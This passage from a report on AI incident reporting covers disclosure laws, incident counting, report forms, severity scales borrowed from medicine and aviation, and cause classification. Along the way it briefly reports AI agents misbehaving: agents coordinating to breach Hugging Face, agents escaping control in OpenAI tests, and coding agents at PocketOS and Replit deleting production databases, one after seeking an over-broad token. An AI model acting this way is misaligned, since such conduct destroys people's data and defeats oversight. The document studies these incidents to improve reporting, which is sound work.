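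The state's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover every security breach linked to an AI company. This is a reasonable reply, because an office that received reports of them all might overlook the serious ones. Arnold and Llerena would require short reports for a wide range of events and detailed reports for a narrower range. They would include model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. Another possibility is to follow NQF's wording, with an entry such as "an agent gains network access that its developer had denied it, regardless of the outcome". This would cover both the breach and the near miss, and nobody would have to prove deception first.

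The EU adopted its legal definition in 2024, but in July 2026 Arnold and Llerena still described the Act's enforcement as yet to come. In California, the duty to report already applies, and the state will begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review. Those summaries will omit events like the Hugging Face breach if officials continue to interpret the law as they did in August.

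New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version had tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026 according to Dunne (2026), also uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California. The three states should therefore be able to compare their reports, but they also share the same gap. In November 2026 California published recommendations that include expanded incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but these have not changed the law.

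### One fault, thousands of users

Incidents are easy to count when each happens in one place at one time. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot in an Amazon warehouse that punctured a can of bear repellent. Fifty-four workers needed treatment and several outlets covered the event, but the AIID has one record of it. In the data used in the paper, 3,805 reports covered 815 incidents, an average of nearly five each. A count of reports would largely measure how interested journalists were.

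Software faults are harder to count. Suppose a chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice to 5,000 people over three months, and 40 of them follow it. This could be one incident, 40 or 5,000. The Hugging Face breach could also be counted in several ways. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the message board they used to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's figure of "tens of thousands of automated actions". The press and state officials still treat the breach as one incident, which seems sensible because the agents had a common purpose and attacked the same company.

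The choice can matter in court. California is suing OpenAI, and the attorney general's office alleges that the company lost control of agents on more than 80 occasions during tests but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents (Radar Digital, *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests*, 2026). The gap may be due to concealment, but nobody can interpret it properly without knowing how each side separated one loss of control from the next.

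If every occurrence got its own record, editors would soon have more than they could handle, because each record takes time to write and adds classification work. If each fault got only one record, a fault that hurt five people would count the same in the totals as one that hurt 5,000.

McGregor and colleagues proposed a compromise for the AIID called a variant, which is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database. In their example, a facial recognition system at a checkpoint repeatedly misidentifies Palestinians. The first known misidentification would get a full record, and each later one would become a variant of it. Every variant has its own number, so people can still cite a particular case. "AIID:50.3" would mean the third variant of incident 50. The prefix identifies the database, so national databases could later use the same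 format without their numbers being confused.

The same proposal introduced the "issue", for a risk that has not yet led to a known harmful event. The AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints but no confirmed misidentification, and therefore had no incident. Some people would say that the system was already an incident because its existence alone violated Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. Classing the reports as an issue keeps them in the database while that argument continues. McGregor and colleagues borrowed the distinction from cybersecurity, where a known software flaw gets an entry whether or not anyone has exploited it. The AIID's editors intend to align their issues with the OECD's hazards.

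Variants work only if editors know what caused each event, and news reports often omit the cause. Paeth and colleagues describe this difficulty with self-driving cars. The AIID has separate records for several crashes involving the same vehicle models, and some had different causes, such as unexpected braking in one and a misread stop sign in another. It also has a record for a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. If any of those accidents also has its own record, it is in the database twice. Anyone using the AIID to count crashes would need to check for these duplicates by hand.

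Other schemes have different units, though few state a rule. The OECD's definition allows a "series of events" to be one incident, which suits a fault that recurs but leaves open where the series ends. AIAAIC's definition requires a "sudden" event, which is a poor fit for harm that builds up over years. NQF ties its events to a patient's encounter with the health system, so a contaminated batch of a drug that harmed 20 patients would presumably count as 20 events. The cybersecurity catalogue that inspired the AIID instead gives each flaw one number, however many computers it affects. Both approaches are reasonable, because a hospital wants to know how many patients it has harmed and a software company needs to know which flaws to fix.

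Some harms don't divide naturally into separate incidents. Russian disinformation campaigns using AI run for years and change over time. The AIID has one record for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, and others for whole campaigns. Another record concerns YouTube's recommendations, which allegedly showed more election fraud content to people who already doubted the result. The alleged harm is to public debate, and it may be impossible to identify any one person the recommendations hurt. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm spread over many people or deployments as an unsolved problem.

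For most faults, though, a database could avoid choosing between one incident and thousands by keeping one record per fault, with separate fields for the number of known occurrences and the number of people affected. Uncertain figures could be given as ranges. The record for the chatbot in the earlier example would list 5,000 occurrences and 40 people who followed the advice. It also helps to store the original reports separately and link them to the record, as the AIID does. If the editors later decide that they merged two different faults, they can divide the reports again, which would be much harder with only a combined summary.

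## What the report form asks for

A reporting form has to be short enough for reporters and detailed enough for the people who receive the reports to act on. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about a new form for reporting flaws in AI systems. Security researchers warned that too many required fields would discourage reporting. AI developers wanted more fields, such as the reporter's country and whether the flaw appeared on the model's own website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product.

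If a form requires an answer that reporters don't have, many of them will guess, and a guess looks the same as a fact once it is in the database. An early version of FLARE-AI had no "unknown" option for the model involved. The designers added one after the experts objected that leaving it out forced incorrect choices. Security researchers supported "unknown" options but wanted a layout that would not tempt people to pick them out of convenience.

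### What a field costs

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing AI reporting schemes, whose forms vary widely in length. OpenAI's form for security flaws has seven fields, four of them required. The form from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, has at least 28 fields, 18 to 20 of them required. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has the longest form, with 53 fields.

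A longer form does not always cover more kinds of information. MITRE's form has 53 fields and covers 19 of the kinds the researchers looked for, while the OECD's covers 21 with 29 fields and FLARE-AI's covers 22 with at most 30. This comparison favours FLARE-AI because the same team drew up the list and designed the form. MITRE's form may also ask for more detail about each attack, which a count of topics would not show.

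Some useful fields are missing from almost all the forms. To reproduce a fault, developers need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the location, but most forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, since that affects which reports they handle first, but only two of the schemes have a field for this.

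There is little direct evidence on how much a longer form reduces reporting. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more of filling in forms. At a WHO meeting in 2016, health officials and experts from 18 countries described incident reporting as labour-intensive and too dependent on paper for staff who already had heavy workloads. Neither source measures how adding a field affects the number or quality of reports. The FLARE-AI team had security researchers report real flaws through a prototype. This exposed confusing terms and missing options, but the team left the effect on reporting rates to future research. The case for short forms therefore rests mainly on what reporters say would put them off.

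The evidence on missing answers is better. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools as well as produce text. The researchers tried to record whether any safeguard had worked or failed, but the sources lacked this information in 390 cases (80%). The field for the agent's access to its tools is "unknown" in all 487. Under the registry's rules, coders must not treat the lack of any mention of a safeguard as evidence that there was none.

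Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, which could have influenced which events they looked for. But this seems unlikely to explain the blanks, since such a company would want to know about failed safeguards. The blanks are more likely there because journalists and outside researchers can't see an agent's permissions unless an insider publishes them.

### How the older forms divide the work

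The American Common Formats have a general part for every event and extra modules for particular types. According to AHRQ (2024), the agency that publishes them, version 1.2 of the hospital formats, from 2012, had three general forms and nine event modules, including falls, medication and blood products, so a nurse reporting a fall could skip the questions about blood. Version 2.0 merges the three general forms into one module, sets out a core of required content and drops the paper forms. AHRQ says it also made this version smaller overall because of the burden of reporting. This suggests that the designers thought they had asked for too much, but it does not show that the shorter version brought in better reports, and uptake of the formats has been poor.

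WHO's Minimal Information Model is shorter still. The basic version has a free-text part and eight categories: the patient's age and sex, the time, the location, the "agents" involved, the incident type, the outcome, the action taken and the reporter's role. A reporter can mark an agent as a suspected cause, a contributing factor or something that limited the harm. WHO recommends the basic version to countries without a reporting system. The advanced version, for countries with a working system, has ten categories, including separate ones for causes, contributing factors and mitigating factors. This order is sensible because causal detail is most useful where somebody has time to check it.

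WHO and the EU tested the model in 2015 on 407 reports from ten European countries, written in 25 formats. Reports from seven of the countries fitted all the categories. An earlier comparison of reports from Belgium, Canada, Denmark and Japan had found that the broad categories were fairly consistent but the detail varied greatly. These trials checked whether existing forms held the same kinds of information, so a form could pass even if the answers in it were wrong. WHO still wants more work on the categories, especially those for causes.

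European aviation law makes a similar division. Regulation 376/2014 lists mandatory fields for the reports that airlines, other aviation organisations and national authorities keep in their databases. The fields common to all reports include a headline, the date, the place, the occurrence category, the event type, a risk classification and a narrative. Further fields apply if the occurrence involves an aircraft, air traffic services, an airport, or damage or injury. None of the common fields covers the cause. An authority may enter "unknown" if nobody has supplied an answer, but it must avoid this as far as possible. The pilot does not have to complete the whole list, since the organisation and the authority can add to the report later.

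This division of work depends on somebody following up. In the comparison reprinted by WHO, Macrae says that other industries expect reports to be inaccurate or incomplete and rely on investigation for a complete account, whereas health care tends to seek accuracy by collecting more data at the start. Few operators of AI databases can follow up with someone who was there, so the designers have a stronger reason to ask for everything at once, even though the people filling in the form often know less about the incident than a pilot reporting one would.

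### The AI forms side by side

The OECD's form draws on four sources: the AIID, the OECD's own AIM, its portal for product recalls and its system for classifying AI. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible criteria from these sources, kept those that appeared in at least three, and added some to fill gaps. This left 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory. This method selects common fields, but reporters may not be able to answer them all. The OECD planned to find out whether they could by opening AIM to public submissions. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, one field lets people from the organisation that developed or deployed the system describe what they did to stop or limit the harm.

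*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for CSET, lists what a mandatory report should contain: the type of incident, the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. CSET's summary also recommends an independent agency to investigate facts that nobody can establish at the time of reporting.

The European Commission's draft form for high-risk AI systems is *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). When the Commission published the draft for consultation, it expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026. A separate template covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable ones.

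FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the form stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which later questions appear, much as the event type does in the Common Formats. The system was still a demonstration in July 2026 and could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

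The Agent Incident Registry differs from the others because its own staff fill in the fields from public sources. The table includes it because it has the clearest rules for missing answers.

| | OECD | CSET | Commission, high-risk systems | FLARE-AI | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Anyone | Mainly organisations with a duty to report | Provider, deployer or representative | Anyone | Registry staff |
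| Required fields | 7 of 29 | Intended for mandatory reports | None marked in the draft | 6 of up to 30 | Source, quotation and the fields on how the agent failed |
| "Unknown" | Optional criteria can stay blank | Later investigation fills gaps | No such option, but the number of users is an estimate | Yes, where an answer needs specialist knowledge | Yes, as an explicit value |
| System details | Context of use, autonomy, interacting systems | Model cards, system cards and datasheets | EU database number, model, serial and batch numbers, software version | Product, model and version | Type of system, capabilities, autonomy, vendor |
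| Harm and people affected | Harm type, severity, groups such as children or businesses | Harm type, severity, frequency, whether it can be remedied | Legal category of harm, number of users | Harm type, groups affected, severity | Whether a real party suffered harm, and how |
| Causes in the first report | Yes, with categories such as misuse and human error | Yes, with detailed categories | "Likely causality" only | Optional | Agent's role and the trigger, as far as sources allow |

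FLARE-AI's form has six required fields: the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, the time and an identifier for the reporter. Contact details are optional. Academic researchers had questioned a section on "responsible factors", because someone outside the company can rarely tell whether training data or hidden instructions led to a fault. They suggested making the section optional and asking only for a best assessment.

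The Commission's draft asks for batch numbers and firmware versions, which suit a machine with an AI component better than a chatbot whose developer can change it overnight. Sidhu and colleagues point out that "end date" could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. They also note that the Commission counts only affected users, although AI systems often harm people who never used them. One example is a person turned down for a job by an employer's screening software.

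Adding fields would not solve all of this. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that the basic records in the AIID and AIAAIC had no fields for cause, severity or software version, and they proposed a 30-field schema with all three. Those fields would help analysts if insiders filled them in, but the blanks in the Agent Incident Registry suggest that editors working from the news would often have to leave the cause empty.

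### First notice, update and final analysis

Staged reporting partly solves this problem by asking for different information at different times. Reporters first give notice that something has happened and name a contact. They add facts in updates as people find them, then explain the causes in a final report. In European aviation, an individual has 72 hours to report an occurrence on the mandatory list, and the organisation then has 72 hours to notify the authority. If the organisation finds a safety risk in its analysis, it sends preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months.

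The Commission's draft has the same stages. The reporter marks the report as initial, follow-up or final, and gives the expected date of the next report. The initial report includes a description, the likely cause, any early findings and the investigations still to come. Only the final report has a field for root causes.

A company can also close a case as "Final (Non-reportable incident)" and explain why, so it can report an event before deciding whether the event meets the legal threshold. This partly answers Arnold and Llerena's objection to California's law.

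Legal deadlines make early answers less reliable. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. After two days, the "likely causality" may be little more than someone's first theory. WHO warns that information from reporters alone may be "early, provisional, partial and possibly incorrect", and says that an incident report seldom gives a definitive view of causes.

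A wrong first theory does little damage if everyone knows it is provisional, but it can mislead when an analyst pools it with the results of finished investigations. A chart of causes would then partly show what people suspect first. In AI incidents that is likely to be the model, because its behaviour is what they saw. Each causal answer should therefore have a date, the name or role of the person who gave it, and a label such as "suspected" or "confirmed after investigation". Later answers should be added without overwriting earlier ones, so that analysts can check how often first theories turn out to be wrong.

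On Sidhu and colleagues' template, reporters mark dates, numbers of people and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. The instructions for the incident description include "Avoid causal explanations", and suspected factors go in a separate section that has "unknown" as an option. But reporters must give the model's version and cannot answer "unknown", so a member of the public who had used a chatbot inside another company's app might have to guess.

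Companies may also hesitate to name a suspected cause because a court might later treat it as an admission of fault. The Commission's high-risk form states that submitting it does not mean concluding that the AI system failed or caused the incident. The Commission's template for general-purpose models has similar wording, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Such statements should make it easier to answer honestly early on, though a company's lawyers may still prefer to answer "unknown".

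### The PocketOS deletion on a minimal form

The PocketOS incident, in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database, shows which parties can answer which questions on a report form. The form below combines WHO's basic categories with Sidhu and colleagues' labels for uncertainty. The answers reconstruct a first notice as it might have been written before the data was recovered, using facts that later became public. The last three columns are judgements about what each party could have known, not a record of what it knew.

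| Field | First answer | Outsider | Deployer (PocketOS) | Developers (Cursor and Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 April 2026 (known) | From the press | Yes | From logs, if kept |
| System | Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 (known) | From the press | Yes | Yes |
| Task | Work in the staging environment (known) | Only if PocketOS says so | Yes | From logs, if kept |
| What the agent did | Sent a delete command for a live storage volume (known) | Only from an insider's account | Yes | From logs, if kept |
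| Outcome | Production data missing, backups apparently gone (provisional) | From the press | Yes, but not whether the data are recoverable | No |
| People affected | Rental firms and their customers (number unknown) | No | Could estimate | No |
| Agent's access | A token covering the whole account (estimated) | Only from an insider's account | Could check | Unlikely |
| Suspected factors | Excessive access, deletion with no undo (provisional) | Could only guess | In part | In part, including the agent's behaviour |
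| Action taken | Attempt to recover the data (in progress) | From the press | Yes | No |

No column is complete. Railway, which hosted the data, was best placed to fill several of the gaps. It could see how its interface had handled the command and whether the data still existed, but it had neither developed nor deployed the agent. A form that accepted reports only from developers and deployers would have excluded Railway, the company that later explained the most. The Commission's draft would at least let Railway report, because the list of submitters includes "Other".

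The wording of the fields matters too. PocketOS could truthfully have written "one" under "number of users affected", since it was the only customer using the agent, but the count would have left out the rental firms with missing reservations. A careful reporter might also answer "yes" to FLARE-AI's second opening question, since someone with bad intent could certainly have used a token with that much access. The reporter would then face questions about an attacker who did not exist.

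The answer about the outcome was the first to need correcting. Once Railway recovered the data, an update would change "missing" to "recovered" and keep the original entry with its date. A second update would add the undo feature that Railway introduced afterwards.

An outsider can still code some of the remaining detail. For the similar Replit deletion of July 2025, Kumar and colleagues classed the agent as "semi-autonomous" because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a task that the user had given it. Public accounts were enough to support that classification, but not to explain why the PocketOS agent went looking for a token. Cursor and Anthropic were better placed to investigate that, and until one of them explained it, the accurate entry on the form would have been "unknown".

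## Grading how severe the harm was

PocketOS would probably have graded the loss of its database as a disaster when it happened, but the event looked much milder once the company had its data back. The actual harm was a few days of missing reservations, while the potential harm was the permanent loss of the company's records. Risk combines potential harm with its likelihood. The risk here depends on how many other companies give a coding agent as much access.

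A severity scale that mixes actual harm with potential harm produces misleading totals. Suppose a pharmacist catches a prescription for ten times the right dose. One nurse records "no harm" because the patient never took the drug, and another records "severe harm" because the dose could have killed the patient. If the hospital persuades staff to report more near misses, its count of severe harm will rise, and an outsider could conclude that it is injuring more patients.

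### Three medical scales and one from aviation

The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), an American body, publishes an index that grades medication errors from A to I. The index considers whether the error reached the patient and how much harm it did. The table matches each category to the nearest grade for physical harm in LFPSE, England's current system. These matches are approximate and based on the wording of the two scales.

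| NCC MERP | Meaning | Nearest grade in England |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | None, if there was no patient |
| B | The error did not reach the patient | No harm |
| C | The error reached the patient but did no harm | No harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it | No harm or low |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment | Low or moderate |
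| F | Temporary harm that caused or prolonged a hospital stay | Moderate or severe |
| G | Permanent harm | Severe |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive | Severe |
| I | Death | Fatal |

The early letters mostly record how far the error got, and the later ones record how badly it hurt the patient, so the index ranks danger poorly. A lethal dose that a nurse stops at the bedside is rated B, below a vitamin tablet given to the wrong patient, which is rated C. The order is also odd near the top, where a patient who nearly dies and then recovers fully (H) ranks above one who permanently loses their hearing (G).

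Researchers have to adapt such scales to grade potential harm. For *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior neonatologists graded each error as if it had reached the child, which ruled out NCC MERP categories A and B. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used WHO's five grades, from none to death, to rate the harm that wrong next steps in a patient's care could cause. Both studies graded only potential harm, so they avoided mixing it with actual harm. *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews* scored the probability of harm separately from the NCC MERP category, which comes closer to measuring risk.

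The AHRQ Harm Scale, part of the Common Formats, covers all types of patient safety event. Version 1.2, from 2012, cut the seven levels of version 1.1 to five: death, severe harm, moderate harm, mild harm and no harm. Severe harm interferes significantly with a patient's functioning or quality of life, and moderate harm interferes less. Mild harm means minimal symptoms or just some extra treatment or monitoring. The scale counts bodily and psychological injury together, and a separate question covers how long the harm lasts.

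England's systems grade only actual harm. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* tells staff to use the best information they have at the time and not to speculate about worse outcomes. Low physical harm means extra observation or minor treatment, with no more than one further visit to a GP or clinic. Moderate harm needs more care than that, but less than two weeks of extra inpatient care or six months of further treatment. Severe harm includes permanent injury, needing emergency treatment to survive, and losing independence for six months or more. Staff grade an incident as fatal if the patient has died and the incident may have contributed to the death.

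The grade therefore depends on the outcome, not the size of the mistake. A hip fracture after a fall in hospital is usually severe, but it is moderate if the patient recovers after a long stay and fatal if the patient dies. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) gives grades for 739,846 incidents from January to March 2026, of which 94.2% did little or no physical harm. Fatal incidents (4,126) outnumbered severe ones (3,611). One likely reason is that an incident is graded fatal if it may have contributed to a death, whereas grading it severe often requires forecasting the patient's condition in six months.

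Aviation's scale for runway incursions, such as a vehicle or aircraft wrongly on a runway, grades how close the aircraft came to a collision, regardless of injuries. Krakowski (2008), in *Runway Safety*, described the four categories to Congress on behalf of the FAA. In category A, the aircraft narrowly avoided a collision. In category B, there was a significant potential for collision, and the aircraft may have needed a last-moment manoeuvre to prevent one. In category C, there was ample time or distance to avoid a collision, and in category D, there were no immediate safety consequences. The FAA had recorded 23 category A and B incursions in fiscal 2008 by mid-September. Krakowski mentioned only one collision, between a small aircraft and a mowing tractor, so a scale based on injuries would have had very few to grade.

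### One near collision on two scales

The table grades three invented runway incursions on the FAA's scale and on England's scale for physical harm, treating the people involved as if they were patients.

| Event | England's physical harm scale | Runway category |
|---|---|---|
| A landing airliner pulls up just in time to miss another that is crossing the runway. The two are carrying 300 people, and there are no injuries. | No harm | A |
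| A driver strays onto a runway, sees an aircraft still far away, brakes hard and sprains a wrist. | Low harm | C |
| A mower crosses a runway with no aircraft nearby. | No harm | D |

On the injury scale, the sprained wrist is the worst of the three events, and the near collision ties with the mower. On the runway scale, the near collision ranks first by a wide margin. An airport that investigated only the events with the highest injury grades would miss the near collision, the event most worth investigating. The runway scale has a gap too. Its categories don't depend on how many people were aboard, so a near miss between two single-seat aircraft would also be an A.

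NHS England partly deals with this problem through a separate question. If the oxygen supply fails in an area with no patients, there is no harm to grade. Staff instead say whether the incident creates an imminent risk of severe harm or death, meaning within two weeks, and which patients are most at risk. National reviewers use the answers to decide what to look at first, though NHS England accepts that the answers are "subjective and speculative". The guidance describes this question only for incidents that involve no patients. A tenfold overdose stopped at the bedside involves an identifiable patient, so staff would code it as "no harm", a category with 473,479 incidents in the first quarter of 2026, and explain the danger in the narrative.

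### How far graders agree

Researchers usually report agreement between graders as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The NCC MERP index has one of the better results. For *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 users of an American error database graded 27 scenarios and reached a kappa of 0.61. Giving some of them a flowchart, on paper or on a computer, made no difference. When the researchers merged the index's nine categories into six, kappa rose to 0.74. Some of that gain was automatic, because two people who had chosen neighbouring categories could now count as agreeing.

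Agreement is lower for the AHRQ scale. Anatchkova, Harik and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, trained nine doctors, nurses and pharmacists and had them grade the same 400 cases. Kappa was 0.51, and the graders agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) tested versions 1.1 and 1.2 on hospital managers, with one survey sent to 921 of them and a later one to 13,280. Kappa was 0.51 for version 1.1 and 0.47 for version 1.2. In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of respondents chose the same grade.

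Cutting the AHRQ scale from seven levels to five therefore didn't help overall, and mostly replaced one difficulty with another. When using the old scale, managers struggled to separate injuries that only needed extra treatment from "temporary harm", and when using the new one they confused moderate harm with the levels on either side. Merging categories after people have answered removes disagreements, but asking them to use a shorter scale with new definitions can create others.

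Agreement has been lower among nurses. Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) found it relatively poor when nurses used AHRQ's definitions. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) asked 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals to grade nine scenarios on a scale adapted from NCC MERP's. Kappa was only 0.21. For a mislabelled specimen, 38% chose moderate harm, 23% severe harm and 36% "sentinel event", which on this scale meant a possible contribution to a death. Some were probably grading what the mix-up could lead to. Almost all the nurses had received patient safety training, but only 40 had practised by discussing cases.

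Severity grades also vary with the grader's profession. Williams and Ashcroft (2009), in *Medication errors*, asked ten doctors, ten nurses, ten pharmacists and ten pharmacy technicians at an English hospital to grade nine medication errors twice on the NRLS scale. Nurses and technicians gave higher mean scores (23.6 and 25) than doctors and pharmacists (both 19.4), and individuals also changed their grades between the two occasions. A ward where nurses write most of the reports could therefore look more dangerous than one where doctors do.

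These studies used different scales, scenarios and graders, so their kappas can't be compared directly. Most also relied on written scenarios, which may be clearer than real reports. But several results suggest that people find it harder to judge effects that are uncertain or have not happened. In *Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system*, pharmacists reached a kappa of 0.86 on whether a drug problem had been resolved but only 0.42 on its severity. The researchers link the lower figure partly to problems that were potential rather than actual. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, GPs reviewing patients' notes often proposed cases of harm that the study team judged to be poor care that had hurt nobody. Two researchers grading patients' complaints for *Getting the whole story* agreed fairly well, with a weighted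 kappa of 0.63, which gives partial credit for near agreement. But they had counted near misses as "no harm" and set aside reports with too little information.

Disagreement over a grade matters most where the grade has consequences. In England, moderate harm or worse triggers the Duty of Candour, a legal duty to tell the patient what happened and apologise. The duty therefore depends on the boundary between low and moderate harm, and American managers had trouble with the equivalent boundary on the AHRQ scale. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* removes another threshold by replacing the "Serious Incident" class with a response in proportion to each case. Hospitals no longer have to argue about whether an incident meets that threshold, although someone still has to decide what response is proportionate.

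### Psychological harm

The NRLS combined physical and psychological harm in one grade. After feedback from staff, patients and families, NHS England gave LFPSE a separate grade for each. Low psychological harm covers distress that needs at most one visit to a GP or clinic, or that disrupts normal activities for no more than a few days. Moderate harm includes distress that needs a course of treatment lasting less than six months, and severe harm includes distress that needs a longer one. Staff don't have to make a diagnosis, and they can change the grade later.

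The separate grade has not yet produced usable statistics. NHS England leaves it out of its figures for early 2026, describing the field as experimental and reporting "low confidence" in the grading. It attributes the problem to users still getting used to the field, but it gave the same explanation a year earlier in *Quarter 4 2024/25 (January to March 2025)*.

The definitions may also be part of the problem. An incident must meet every listed condition to count as low physical harm, but only one to count as low psychological harm. A patient who needs three months of counselling but resumes normal activities within two days meets one condition for low psychological harm and another for moderate. Staff still have to complete the psychological harm field whenever an incident directly involves a patient. One practical benefit of grading psychological harm separately is that severe distress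 after a minor injury is enough to trigger the Duty of Candour.

AI databases can't easily avoid this difficulty, because many AI incidents cause distress or damage someone's reputation without any physical injury. A nurse can ask the patient how they are, but a database editor working from a news story may have only a relative's or lawyer's account, and no way to tell whether the distress lasted two days or a year.

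### Severity in the AI schemas

CSET's framework separates actual from potential harm, but its distinction between tangible and intangible harm does not measure severity. A year of anxiety is an intangible harm, yet it is worse than a scratched bumper, which is a tangible one. Grading tangible harm as more severe would put most psychological and reputational harm at the bottom of the scale.

The MIT tracker comes closest to a medical scale. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), it scores each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Each kind has separate scores for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so each incident has 30 scores. Because each kind is scored separately, nobody has to decide whether a broken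 arm is worse than a lost house. Analysts should keep the inferred scores apart from the direct ones, or a harm that a language model inferred will count the same as a reported one.

None of the ten kinds is psychological or reputational. If a chatbot left a teenager severely distressed but physically unhurt, the model would have to score the distress under another kind, perhaps malicious content, or leave it out. The scores also don't show who suffered the harm. *AI Harmonics* (2025) contrasts this with AIAAIC's data, where one incident can have several severity values, each for a different group of people and category of harm. For the chatbot incident, AIAAIC's data could record severe harm to the teenager and minor harm to the chatbot's developer.

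OECD AIM also separates actual from potential harm by dividing events into incidents and hazards, but it does not grade the potential harm. The near collision and the stray mower would both count as hazards.

None of these three schemas seems to have had a trial like the medical ones, in which many people grade the same events. MIT's comparison of language models for the tracker tests how well the models code incidents more than how reliable the scale is. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* analyses the tracker's scores as data, and *AI Harmonics* suggests doing the same, so neither shows that different people would give the same scores. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, includes a rare test of agreement. Two coders worked separately on 150 of the incidents, and their agreement was acceptable on the category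 of harm but only moderate on "worst-case" flags. As in medicine, identifying the type of harm may be easier than judging how bad it could be.

Harm spread over many people is the hardest to grade. NHS England's form has room for ten patients per incident. If there are more, staff need only code the most seriously harmed patient and can describe the rest in the narrative, so a fault that slightly harms 11 patients can get the same grade as one that slightly harms 1,100. The number of people covered by a single AI incident record varies far more. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Using a language model, they estimated that the 12 matching records for 2025 covered between 10,014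 and 110,025 cases. Six records each concerned one person and three described safety tests. The other three were composites, including one based on a statement from OpenAI about its users.

A single severity grade could not describe both a record of one death and a record of thousands of troubling conversations. Each record could instead give a range for the number of people affected at each grade and, in a separate field, the worst harm to any one person. Sidhu and colleagues point out that reporters may not know the number harmed when they first report, and suggest making that number optional or leaving it for a follow-up.

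## Classifying causes

Coders who assign a cause to an event are claiming that it would have gone differently without that cause, whereas a severity grade describes the harm that the event did or could have done. A coder who lists the access token as a cause of the PocketOS deletion is claiming that the agent could not have deleted the live database if the token had covered only the staging environment. Nobody can observe that alternative directly, so the coder needs evidence of how the system worked as well as an account of what went wrong.

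Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, distinguishes two meanings of "cause". A sufficient cause makes the outcome inevitable if nothing else changes, like the fall of the first domino in a row. Without a necessary or "but-for" cause, the outcome would not have happened. Accident investigators usually mean a necessary cause. Many people probably keep powerful tokens on their machines without losing a database, so the token was at most a necessary cause.

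Every event has countless but-for causes. For example, an injured worker would not have been hurt if they had stayed at home that day. Hopkins therefore recommends concentrating on causes that someone can control. This is sensible, but two coders who agree on all the facts can still list different causes if they have different people in mind to fix the problem.

Hopkins also mentions statistical causes, as in "smoking causes lung cancer". Incident records alone can't establish these. If half of recorded agent failures involved an overly powerful access token, the reason could be that half of all agents have one.

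### Finding causes and sorting them

Cause coding combines two tasks, working out which factors mattered and choosing a category for each. A coder with a narrative and a drop-down menu tends to do both at once, and can end up searching the narrative for factors that fit the listed categories.

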